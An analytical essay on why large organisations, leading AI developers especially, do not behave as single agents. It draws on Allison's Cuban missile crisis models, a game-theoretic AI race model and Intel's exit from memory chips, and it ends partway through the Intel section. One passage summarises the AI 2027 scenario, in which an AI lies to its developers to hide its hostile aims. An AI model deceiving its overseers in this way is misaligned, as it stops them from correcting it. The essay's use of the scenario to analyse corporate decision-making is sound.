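# Why large organisations do not behave like single agents, and how to predict what they do

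## What it means to treat a company as one agent

The single-agent model is a method of predicting what an organisation will do by treating it as one person. The person making the prediction assigns the organisation one set of goals and one set of beliefs, then asks which action would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. Political scientists apply this method to states and call it the unitary actor model, and the profit-maximising firm in economics textbooks is a version of it. People often reason this way about companies, for example when they predict Google's actions by saying it wants to protect its search business, or OpenAI's by saying it thinks it is ahead.

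Researchers who study organisations have questioned treating a company as one agent since the 1940s, arguing that a company with thousands of staff has no single mind that holds its goals and beliefs and makes its choices. Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis later made this criticism famous. It matters for AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because governments, rivals and the public keep trying to predict whether these companies will release a risky model, keep a promise or slow down.

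### The procedure and its defence

A careful forecaster who treats a company as one agent works in three steps. The first is to assign the company goals, usually based on its mission, its sources of income or its past conduct. The second is to assign it beliefs, which outsiders mostly take from public facts, assuming that the company knows at least as much as they do. The third is to calculate which action best serves those goals, given those beliefs. Suppose a developer could release a new model today or test it for another month. Releasing today would earn an extra $200 million, and the tests would remove a 2 per cent chance of a failure costing $5 billion. The tests are then worth 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the extra earnings, so a company that cares only about money releases today. If the forecaster thinks the company also cares about the people a failure would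 hurt, the failure counts as a loss of more than $5 billion, and the answer may change.

Much of the appeal of treating a company as one agent is that an outsider can do it in an afternoon without knowing who reports to whom, which companies tend to keep private. Economists have a stronger defence. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that under competition, firms that stumble on profitable conduct survive and others copy them, so the survivors look like profit maximisers even if nobody inside them was maximising profit. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that a theory of the firm should be judged by its predictions. He gave the example of an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry.

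Shared ownership also gives employees a common interest. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion above their exercise price on 30 June 2026. Every employee who holds options gains when the company's value rises, though they may still disagree about which decision would raise it.

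Competitive selection of the kind Alchian described needs many firms and frequent failures, and the AI industry has few of either. Competitive pressure also varies between developers. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quoted Micah Hill-Smith of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, who called having the best model "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well in AI without it because of its chips, cloud business and applications. On that view, the profit-maximising version of the single-agent model should work better for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Google.

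Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, used to hold something like the economists' view of his own industry. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had assumed that if something made the company money, somebody would already be doing it, and if it didn't, nobody would allow it. He now thinks this is "incredibly wrong". In financial markets, many people work full time to find mispriced assets and trade on them, but companies generally employ nobody to look for missed opportunities across the whole firm. The people who might notice one are busy with other work.

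Nanda is describing what the safety team he runs was able to get done, so his evidence covers one small part of one company. In a more commercial example that supports the same conclusion, three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model came from the company's failure to prioritise coding when rivals were already ahead in it. But a single person can misjudge a market too, so the episode is only weak evidence against the assumption that companies act as one, and stronger evidence against the assumption that they calculate well.

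### Two pictures of AI developers

The single-agent model appears in its purest form in game theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

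If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams face the same problem and choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. That costs it ε/*n*.

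Gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose *s* = 1/5, and the chance is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity *e* among the five teams lowers the chance to 60 per cent.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, giving teams more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities. In the last case the leading team can see how close its rival is, and gives up just enough safety to stay in front.

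Each team in this model has a single level of caution, *s*. In a real company, the level of caution depends on many smaller decisions made by different people, such as how long the testers get, how strict the filters are and how many security engineers the budget covers. It is also unclear what it would mean for a team of thousands to "know" its own capability, when the people who ran the tests know it but the people who set the launch date may not.

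The model's general prediction, that fiercer rivalry wears down precautions, may hold even for companies that are nothing like single agents. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could reach the equilibrium by trimming their safety a little at a time, each in response to the others. Nobody has to calculate the equilibrium for this to happen. A dozen managers would produce it if each gave up a few days of testing because a competitor had just launched. The model is much less useful for predicting which safeguard will go first, or who inside the company will refuse.

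Scenario writers also treat a company as one agent, as the race model does. In *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, researchers at an invented developer named OpenBrain discover that their AI has lied to them about research that could expose its hostile aims. The news leaks, and "OpenBrain decides" whether to press on or go back to a less capable model while China is a few months behind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. It also recalls one ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain "learns" that its best model is misaligned, meaning that the model pursues aims its makers did not intend, and shuts it down.

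The word "learns" here summarises several steps. Somebody has to notice the evidence, a team lead has to believe it, a person with the authority to stop the model has to hear of it in time, and engineers whose own work depends on that model have to switch it off. A story that spans several years has to simplify, but *AI 2027* does mention that the officials at OpenBrain and the US Department of Defense who make the choice would personally lose power by slowing down. That remark departs from the single-agent model, since it explains a company's choice by the interests of the people who make it. The simplification matters because of the story's audience. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced its sequel in 2026, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance.

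### Many people, little attention

In the example of the developer considering a month of testing, someone in sales knows about the $200 million. The 2 per cent is an opinion in the safety team, and the $5 billion is a guess by the lawyers. The single-agent model combines these numbers in one calculation, but there may be nobody at the company who has seen all of them.

The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations*, sets out what this does to each part of the procedure. An organisation's beliefs are an amalgam of what separate departments concluded by separate methods, often under pressure from people with a stake in the answer. Its goals can change quickly when the balance between departments changes. It can pursue two policies at once that defeat each other, because different offices chose them. And the link between an executive's order and what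 the staff then do is loose. Little compares the situation with Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, and a small example shows why. Three departments rank three options for a new model:

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Release to all | Release to a few customers | Hold back |
| Safety | Release to a few customers | Hold back | Release to all |
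| Legal | Hold back | Release to all | Release to a few customers |

By two votes to one, the departments prefer releasing to all over releasing to a few, releasing to a few over holding back, and holding back over releasing to all. Each department's preferences are consistent, but the company as a whole has no most-preferred option, so a forecaster who starts by assigning it goals has no overall preference to base them on.

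Arrow proved that no voting rule can reliably avoid such trouble while meeting a few modest conditions. One condition is that no single voter dictates the result. The comparison with companies weakens here, because a company has a boss who can rank the options. The difficulty then is how many rankings one boss can make, and with what information.

Herbert Simon put that limit at the centre of the study of organisations. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he argued that people decide with a fraction of the relevant knowledge, look at few alternatives, and take the first option that is good enough, which he later called *satisficing*. Organisations get around the limit by splitting decisions up. Senior people fix some of the premises, such as a budget or a deadline, and others decide within them. The drawback is that people come to see the company from the viewpoint of their own role. DeWitt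 Dearborn and Simon tested this in 1958 by giving 23 executives from one firm the same long case about a steel company and asking for its most important problem. In this tiny sample, five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other seventeen.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things and bargain over them without ever fully settling. They called this the "quasi-resolution of conflict". For example, sales staff want every product in stock, factory managers want long runs of one product, and finance staff want little money tied up in the warehouse. The firm sets a tolerable level for each aim rather than working out the best trade-off, leaves each department to its own problem, and turns to whichever target is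 currently being missed. Stocks may go up in spring after customers complain and down in autumn after the finance department does. An observer who treats the company as one agent would think it had changed its mind, even though the people involved wanted the same things all year.

If Cyert and March are right, a company's past conduct is also a poorer guide to its goals than it looks. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the internal dynamics of AI companies, says it is unclear how a company's behaviour in lobbying carries over to its decisions about deploying a superhuman AI. The lobbyists and the people who approve a deployment may hardly know one another.

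Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, describes his workplace in a way that fits Cyert and March's account of firms. He told 80,000 Hours that Gemini, Google's main AI model, must satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, including speed, safety and command of many languages. A change meant to improve one has unforeseen effects on others, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah advises outsiders to think of the company as "apathetic" and to show it exactly what to do and why nothing else will suffer. This again treats the company as a single agent, but an indifferent one rather than a greedy or malicious one. Shah says the company does care, and offers the model as a shortcut. A well-chosen simplification of this kind may be the best tool available to people who can't see inside the company.

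### Why size matters

Nanda says a company stops behaving like one decision maker at "more than, say, 1,000 people". If each manager has seven direct subordinates, four levels hold 1 + 7 + 49 + 343 = 400 people, and five hold 2,801. A company of 1,000 therefore needs five levels, and news from the bottom passes through three people before it reaches the chief executive. The number of pairs who might need to talk grows with the square of the headcount, from 45 pairs among ten people to 499,500 among 1,000. The chief executive's time does not grow with the headcount. Someone who works 3,000 hours a year, close to 58 hours every week, has three hours a year for each of 1,000 employees, with no time left for customers, investors or governments.

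The leading AI developers are well past this size. OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources (carried by The Indian Express as *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*). Anthropic reported 5,300 staff as of 30 September 2026 in its stock market filing, according to IBTimes UK. The latest count for Google DeepMind, from The Information, is about 5,600 in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier.

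| Organisation | Staff | Levels, at seven subordinates each | Possible pairs | Minutes per employee in the head's 3,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1,000 | 5 | 499,500 | 180 |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | 6 | 10.1 million | 40 |
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 6 | 14.0 million | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 5,600 | 6 | 15.7 million | 32 |

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If its chief executive had divided a working year equally among them, each would have got more than three hours. The company is now more than five times that size, so anyone who formed a picture of it then has a much smaller company in mind.

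A thousand people is a rule of thumb, not a precise threshold. If each manager has seven subordinates, a company needs a fifth level at 401 people and a sixth at 2,802, and both figures rise if each manager has ten. The kind of work also matters. Five thousand people in identical shops may need less coordination than five hundred who all change the same AI model.

### Delegation and escalation

The head of a company, with half an hour a year for each employee, has to leave most decisions to others. *Delegation* means leaving a class of decisions to someone lower in the hierarchy, within limits set above. The person with the right to decide does not always control the outcome, as Intel's history illustrates. Here, a decision's *stakeholders* are the people or departments inside the organisation who have an interest in it and some means to affect it. Nanda describes them as responsible for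 protecting different things that the organisation values. A few hold a *blocking right*, the power to stop an action alone. For example, a lawyer has one if a launch requires their signature, but not if the launch team only has to consult them. *Escalation* means passing a disagreement that stakeholders cannot resolve up to a manager who has authority over all sides.

*What do executives do, anyway?* (2019), an essay by the software executive Avery Pennarun, reduces escalation to a rule drawn from a management book by Andy Grove of Intel: the lead person on each side of a dispute meets with the lowest manager to whom both ultimately report. Suppose the lead for a new product wants to launch on Monday and the lead for safety testing wants two more weeks. If both work under the same head of model development, the dispute goes no higher. If one reports up through the product division and the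 other through research, it may go all the way to the chief executive. In a company with seven equal divisions, the chief executive is the lowest common manager for about six in seven pairs of employees picked at random.

Under Pennarun's rule, the two leads reach a settlement before the meeting, perhaps a launch on Monday with the riskiest feature switched off for two weeks, and the manager ratifies it. The meeting still influences the settlement, because both leads know they must defend it to a boss who cares equally about both their groups. Pennarun wants the leads to make the choice because the manager knows too little to make it. An executive with 8,000 people below them and 2,000 working hours a year has 15 minutes a year for each, and so is the least informed person at any meeting. If the executive breaks ties anyway, the leads can stop thinking about the company's good and argue for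 their own side. If the executive refuses to hear the dispute, whoever pushes hardest wins, or the two groups go separate ways. Pennarun thinks small companies avoid most of this because their founders can still understand the problems themselves.

Pennarun is describing how executives ought to behave, and many do not behave that way. In Nanda's account of large organisations, by contrast, a contested decision moves up until it reaches someone senior enough to make it. A forecaster needs to know which is happening. If the manager ratifies an agreement between the two leads, the outcome depends on what both leads will accept, and the chief executive's opinions matter mainly because both anticipate them. The outcome depends on the manager's own views, and on who briefed them last, when the manager makes the decision.

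At Google DeepMind, for example, Shah's team can advise against releasing a model but cannot block it. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. Shah doesn't think the team needs a veto, and sees its job as giving decision makers the right information. If something looks wrong, Shah raises it with Anca Dragan, Shah's manager, who helped lead the later stages of Gemini's training at the time of the interview (December 2025, according to Wiblin). If Dragan agrees, the objection goes up another level as a recommendation not to launch.

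Nolan reported that the top of that chain changed in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Pichai. An objection from Shah's team may now go to a different person on its way up, even if Google's goals are the same as they were in July.

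## The Cuban missile crisis and Allison's three models

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in western Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later and spent most of a week in secret debate with about fifteen advisers, the Executive Committee or ExCom. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade to keep out further weapons and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles already there. On 27 October a Soviet general in Cuba ordered his men to shoot down another U-2, and its pilot was killed. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

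The crisis ought to suit the single-agent model, because a small group met daily about one problem and the president gave it far more attention than a chief executive can give most decisions. If departments and routines shaped the result even here, they probably matter more in a company's ordinary business.

### Three explanations of one government

Most analysts explain a government's act by finding a goal that the act would serve. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) called this Model I and proposed two alternatives. He developed them further in *Essence of Decision* (1971). Model I is the single-agent model applied to a state. We call the other two the "routines model" and the "bargaining model".

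| | Single-agent model (Model I) | Routines model (Model II) | Bargaining model (Model III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A choice by the nation | An output of one organisation, such as a patrol or a report | The outcome of bargaining among officials |
| Form of explanation | The goal for which the act was the best means | The existing routines that produced the act | Who took part, what each wanted and how much influence each had |
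| Kind of prediction | An act becomes less likely as its cost rises | Tomorrow's conduct will differ little from today's | Officials argue for what their jobs make important, and policy shifts when influence does |

Kennedy's advisers had to choose among such explanations during the crisis. On 26 October, Khrushchev offered in a letter to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A letter the next morning also demanded the removal of American missiles in Turkey. Some in Washington suspected a coup or pressure from Kremlin hardliners, which would fit the bargaining model. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013), Viktor Yesin, a retired general who served in Cuba as a young missile officer, gives an explanation closer to the routines model. He says that the tougher letter was written first and that slow staff at the Soviet foreign ministry sent it late. Soviet records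 opened in the 1990s support a single-agent explanation, in which Khrushchev decided that an American attack was less likely than he had feared and demanded more.

The routines model draws on Simon and on Cyert and March. Its central idea is the *standard operating procedure*, a routine fixed in advance that a unit follows whatever the occasion. Hundreds of people can act together only if they have rehearsed what to do, so a leader in a crisis chooses from the few actions they have rehearsed. Allison's example is Tsar Nicholas II in 1914. A partial mobilisation might have suited the tsar's purposes better, but his army had prepared only a full one.

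In the bargaining model the actors are individual officials, and the government may do something none of them wanted. Allison summed up one of the model's propositions in the phrase "where you stand depends on where you sit". When Congress investigated the B-36 bomber in 1949, Admiral Radford called the plane a bad gamble with national security, while the Secretary of the Air Force praised its power to destroy distant targets without a ground war. Knowing each man's job would have been enough to predict his testimony. Allison thought the rule worked best for recurring questions such as budgets and weapons purchases.

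Allison also used the models to predict when North Vietnam would surrender, which was still an open question. The single-agent model predicted surrender when the losses from fighting exceeded the gains, so more bombing should bring it sooner. The routines model predicted a later surrender, because armies report too favourably on their own performance. The bargaining model predicted surrender when power in Hanoi passed to officials who had long thought the war futile. North Vietnam never surrendered. The United States withdrew its troops in 1973, four years after a change of president, so the bargaining model described the end of the war quite well, although Allison had applied it to North Vietnam's government rather than the American one.

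It is hard to say what such a result proves, because the models are so loosely specified. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, tried to classify them by four assumptions: whether there is one decision maker or several, whether several decision makers share goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they are fully informed. The single-agent model was easy to classify, but the other two kept falling into the same category, since Allison's organisations also have conflicting goals and his bargaining officials also misunderstand one another. Evidence for one of these two models may therefore be equally good evidence for the other.

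Bendor and Hammond also complain that many of Allison's predictions do not follow from his assumptions. For example, he predicts that a president in a nuclear crisis will rely on an improvised group rather than a formal council. Nothing in the idea of bargaining implies this, so even if it is true, we learn little about whether governments bargain by confirming it. The bargaining model also includes everything from an official's formal powers to his metabolism, with no indication of how much each factor matters. A forecaster can therefore fit it to almost any event afterwards, but it is little help in predicting one.

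### Blockade or air strike

The ExCom considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret offer to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. In the single-agent explanation, the United States chose the blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less violent than a strike. It left the next move to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by turning his ships around. If fighting started, it would be at sea in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was far stronger. Kennedy could also still bomb the sites later. The blockade's main drawback was that it did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba.

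Allison thought this account missed the reason the air strike had been rejected. Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" strike limited to the missiles. Air Force planners started from their existing plans for a war against Castro and proposed up to 500 flights against missile sites, airfields, storage depots and the guns facing the American base at Guantánamo. They had classed the missiles as mobile, so they thought only heavy bombing could be sure of destroying them. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the attack, told Kennedy he could not guarantee that a surgical strike would be more than 90 per cent effective. In the second week civilian analysts found that moving one of these missiles took six days, and a surgical strike became an option again. Allison concluded that Sweeney's figure was false, and that the Air Force's habits had deprived the president of the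 option he preferred.

Later evidence is more favourable to Sweeney. Kennedy's secret recordings show General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telling him on the first day that no strike would destroy every missile. Yesin counts six Soviet missile units in Cuba with four launch batteries each. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of those 24 batteries would have left two or three able to fire at American cities. He also says the Americans had found only five of the six units by 27 October. CIA reports from that week list six sites, so he may be wrong about that. Either way, a president had good reason to reject the strike even at 90 per cent. The planners did inflate the attack, as Allison said, but their caution about a smaller one was sound.

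The bargaining model focuses on how the majority formed. Kennedy spent Wednesday 17 October campaigning in Connecticut. By the time he returned, his brother Robert, his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had united in support of a blockade. The Joint Chiefs, the CIA director John McCone and the former Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted an air strike. In Allison's view, who was on each side influenced Kennedy more than what they argued. Allison thinks an air strike would probably have followed if the missiles had appeared in April 1961, before Robert Kennedy and Sorensen joined such discussions.

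The officials' jobs seem to have predicted their opinions only some of the time. The Joint Chiefs argued for the attack they had been preparing, which fits the rule that where people stand depends on where they sit. But McNamara, who oversaw the same armed forces as Secretary of Defense, at first argued that the missiles made little difference. Robert Kennedy, as Attorney General, had no obvious stake in the choice between a blockade and an air strike.

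Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, had a simpler explanation for the majority. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) he pointed out that a president chooses most of the important players and sets the rules they play by. The men who persuaded Kennedy to choose a blockade included his brother, whom he had appointed. Krasner argued that even departments the president ignores take account of his values, since they may suffer if they cross him. He also thought Allison's view was dangerous, because if policy comes from bargaining that nobody controls, leaders have an excuse for their failures and voters have nobody to hold responsible. Krasner's point about appointments is evidence against the bargaining model, though the danger he saw in it is not. The point suggests that an outsider can predict a good deal from the boss's values, at least on questions the boss attends to.

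Bendor and Hammond also ask why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. He may have to if they have allies in Congress or know things he doesn't. Otherwise he can listen and then decide, which is what Kennedy seems to have done. Acheson left his meeting with Kennedy in no doubt that the president would make the decision, and there is no sign that Kennedy still preferred something else when he chose the blockade. The advisers may also have shared the same goals and disagreed only about what each action would lead to, in which case they would have tried to persuade each other and had little reason to trade concessions.

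The hierarchy can still affect a decision because it determines which proposals are compared at which level, an effect that Bendor and Hammond think Allison neglected. For example, in the 1950s the Air Force and the Navy disagreed over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea. One plan would have reorganised the services into commands for all-out war, limited war and continental defence. This would have moved the dispute inside a single command, where a different person might have settled it. Under Andy Grove's rule about the lowest common manager, redrawing a company's organisation chart likewise changes who hears a dispute.

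Allison's book emphasised another supposed failure of presidential control, involving the American missiles in Turkey. He believed that Kennedy had ordered their removal well before the crisis and that his officials had not carried out the order. The historian Barton Bernstein showed in 1980 that Kennedy had asked only for a study of how to remove them. Allison and Philip Zelikow rewrote the book in 1999 using newly opened records. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, acknowledged the original's influence but judged that the new edition still did not explain the crisis and left some of the old conceptual problems unsolved.

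The single-agent model explains the choice of a blockade well if we replace the aims and fears of "the United States" with Kennedy's own. The bargaining model helps explain the timing, since Kennedy began the week wanting an air strike and three people he trusted helped change his mind. Neither explanation depends on the claim that the Air Force misled him.

### The Navy and the blockade line

Allison claimed that the Navy had disregarded a presidential order. On 23 October the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested stopping Soviet ships nearer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy's aides later wrote that he agreed at once and overruled the Navy's objections. Allison checked this against the ships' positions. On 26 October sailors boarded a freighter, the *Marucla*, 180 miles north-east of Nassau, after trailing it overnight. From this he calculated that the destroyers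 must still have been on their original line, an arc 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. A Soviet tanker had also reached Havana too early to have been the one the Navy officially stopped first. Allison inferred that the Navy had resisted moving the line and that Kennedy had let some ships through to gain time.

Allison's evidence is also consistent with a Navy that obeyed. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), that the president brought the line in from 800 miles to 500, where Allison found the destroyers. The tanker needs no special explanation, because the blockade covered weapons, not oil. Joseph Bouchard went through the naval records for *Command in Crisis* (1991) and found no defiance. The 500-mile line kept American ships out of range of aircraft based in Cuba, and the Navy moved it closer at the end of October.

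Allison also repeated the story that Soviet ships stopped as they approached the line on 24 October, which the Secretary of State described as the other side blinking. Michael Dobbs showed in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that the ships carrying missiles had turned back the day before, hundreds of miles away. The president's advisers misread events because news of the ships' movements reached them late. This delay supports the routines model, though Allison did not make that argument.

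McNamara and the Navy clashed over procedure. In an account Allison took from the journalist Elie Abel, McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and said the answer was in there. McNamara wanted to use the blockade to send Khrushchev a message, and he feared that the Navy would run it as an ordinary blockade.

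But the manual also allowed the United States to mount a blockade within two days of announcing it. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the Americans would have done if they had needed to invent every procedure on the spot. They think Allison reversed Simon's argument. Simon started from the limits of individual attention and saw routines as a way for people to achieve more together, whereas Allison started from a perfectly rational government, which makes any routine look clumsy by comparison.

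They also dispute the assumption that simple rules produce simple, predictable conduct. Chess has six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet nobody will ever exhaust its possible games. A disaster relief agency may follow its procedures exactly, but nobody can say where its staff will be next month without knowing where the floods will be. Routines can therefore be a good basis for prediction, but only for someone who knows both the routine and the situation that will trigger it. An organisation can also be more reliable than its parts. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work independently on one crucial component. If each of three teams has an even chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

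### The late flight

No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October, while the Soviets were building missile sites there. The gap began with a deliberate choice by the officials who approved flights over Cuba. They met on 10 September, the day after Chinese forces shot down a U-2 flown by a Taiwanese pilot. They feared that losing another plane would cause an international outcry and end U-2 flights altogether, so they kept the planes away from the western end of the island, where Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were nearly ready.

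On 19 September the heads of the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. A CIA agent had seen the tail of one a week earlier, but Allison found that the agent's report took nine days to reach headquarters and arrived two days after the estimate. Speeding up such reports would have put agents in danger. Refugees had been reporting missiles in Cuba since 1959, before the Soviets had sent any arms, so analysts had learned to discount their reports.

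A late discovery is not in itself a sign that a government is divided. Bendor and Hammond fault Allison's version of the single-agent model for leaving out uncertainty and the other side's reactions, and they illustrate the point with a game about inspecting Cuba. The United States can inspect closely or casually, and the Soviets can install missiles or not. The payoffs to the United States are:

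| | Soviets install missiles | Soviets do not |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect closely | 1 | −1 |
| Inspect casually | −1 | 2 |

The Americans gain from inspecting closely only if the Soviets install missiles, and the Soviets want to install missiles only if the Americans are not inspecting closely. So neither side can settle on a fixed policy, and each has to be unpredictable. Suppose the Soviets install missiles with probability *q*. Close inspection is then worth *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 to the Americans, and casual inspection is worth −*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 3*q*. The two are equal when *q* = 3/5, and the Americans are willing to vary what they do only at that value.

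The numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Even a perfectly unified and rational government would sometimes not be looking when it mattered. The caution in September could have been a reasonable gamble of this kind.

The delay in October is harder to explain as the decision of a single agent. By the end of September an intelligence officer, Colonel Wright, had noticed that anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba formed the same trapezoid that protected missile bases in the Soviet Union. On 4 October the committee agreed to send a plane. A single agent that had decided the risk was worth taking would have sent it on the next clear day. Instead, according to Allison, the State Department pressed for drones, and the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilot should go. Defense officials said a man in uniform would cause less trouble if he were shot down. The CIA replied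 that its planes were better at avoiding missiles. The argument grew out of an old quarrel over who controlled U-2 intelligence. The Air Force won on 9 October, but its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's version of the plane.

Allison's details need some correction. Major Richard Heyser flew the mission on 14 October, not Rudolf Anderson, the pilot who died two weeks later. According to CIA records, cloud over Cuba caused some of the delay in the last five days. The quarrel therefore explains only part of the ten-day delay. But the bargaining model is the only one of the three in which officials who agree that a flight is urgent would spend days deciding who should make it.

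### The missile sites among the palms

The Soviets took great care to hide the missiles on their way to Cuba. Yesin and his comrades learned where they were going only when their ship was in the Atlantic, more than a month after their unit received its orders. Khrushchev planned to announce the missiles during a visit to Cuba in November, when it would be too late to stop him. Yet the launch sites were easy to recognise from the air.

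The missile units brought camouflage nets with them, which would be odd if nobody cared about hiding the sites. This counts against one single-agent explanation, that Moscow did not mind the missiles being seen. On that explanation, the Soviets might have taken Kennedy's public statements that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba as a hint that he would tolerate them if they stayed out of the news.

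In his 1971 book, Allison attributed the exposed sites to routine, saying that the crews had built them as they always had at home. Bendor and Hammond accept that the layout may have had sound engineering reasons, and Yesin's account supports this. Whatever the crews' habits, the equipment had to stand in a straight line so that they could raise the missiles onto their launch pads. CIA analysts recognised the line because U-2s had photographed similar units in the Soviet Union before 1960.

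The camouflage nets were standard issue for missile units and made for the conifer forests of the Soviet Union, but the crews had to use them in groves where the palms stood 10 to 20 metres apart. To keep the operation secret, only a few General Staff officers had planned it. Yesin says that none of them was a missile specialist and that they assumed the usual equipment would do. The political leaders had also set a deadline of 1 November. The units arrived late and short of digging machinery, and the men worked 16 to 18 hours a day in heavy rain, so they could give little attention to camouflage.

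Bargaining may also have played a part. Soviet participants later recalled that Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who had visited Cuba that spring, assured Khrushchev that the palm trees would hide the missiles. Biryuzov had taken command of the missile forces only in April, after years in air defence, and he was reporting to a leader who plainly wanted to go ahead.

The best defence of the single-agent model is that a rational planner might accept worse camouflage to protect secrecy. In a foreword to Yesin's paper, Allison and Andrei Kokoshin note that consulting more people would have increased the risk of a leak, and secrecy was the leadership's highest priority. This explains why the planning circle was small, but not why it didn't include one officer who knew how to hide a missile. Yesin was a missile officer himself and may overrate what his colleagues could have done, since no net could have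 given those groves the cover of a forest. Even so, of the three puzzles, this one depends most on the routines model. An outsider reasoning from Khrushchev's aims would have expected better camouflage. To predict the nets, the outsider would have needed to know what Soviet missile units normally packed and who was missing from the planning.

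## Intel's exit from memory chips: how decisions are delegated

The camouflage nets that Soviet missile crews took to Cuba were standard equipment, and no senior leader seems to have thought about them. A standing rule about factory schedules had a much larger effect at Intel, the American chip maker. It moved the company out of the business that had made it successful, memory chips, while top managers still described memory chips as central to the company.

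Robert Burgelman, a management scholar at Stanford, worked out how this happened by interviewing Intel's managers, and published a full account in *Fading Memories* (1994). The other main source is *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) by Andy Grove, Intel's president at the time. The two men taught a course together at Stanford, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection.

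### The memory company

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 to make memory chips. Its first great success was the 1103, a dynamic random access memory (DRAM) chip released in 1970. DRAM holds the data a computer is working on. In 1972, when Intel had 1,002 employees, the 1103 brought in more than 90 per cent of the company's $23.4 million revenue, according to *半導体の歴史*, a history by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

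Intel had little competition in DRAMs until 1974. By the end of the decade about a dozen companies had caught up, as Commoncog recounts, and then NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu overtook the Americans in manufacturing. TrendForce reports that the Japanese companies' yields (the proportion of chips that work) were up to 40 per cent higher. By 1984 Intel was a minor supplier. Its share of the DRAM market had fallen from 83 per cent in 1974 to 1.3 per cent, according to *History*, by the investment writer findvalue23. Other estimates of the 1984 share are 2 to 3 per cent (the strategy scholar Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*) and 4 to 5 per cent (a blog at the chip-design company Cadence).

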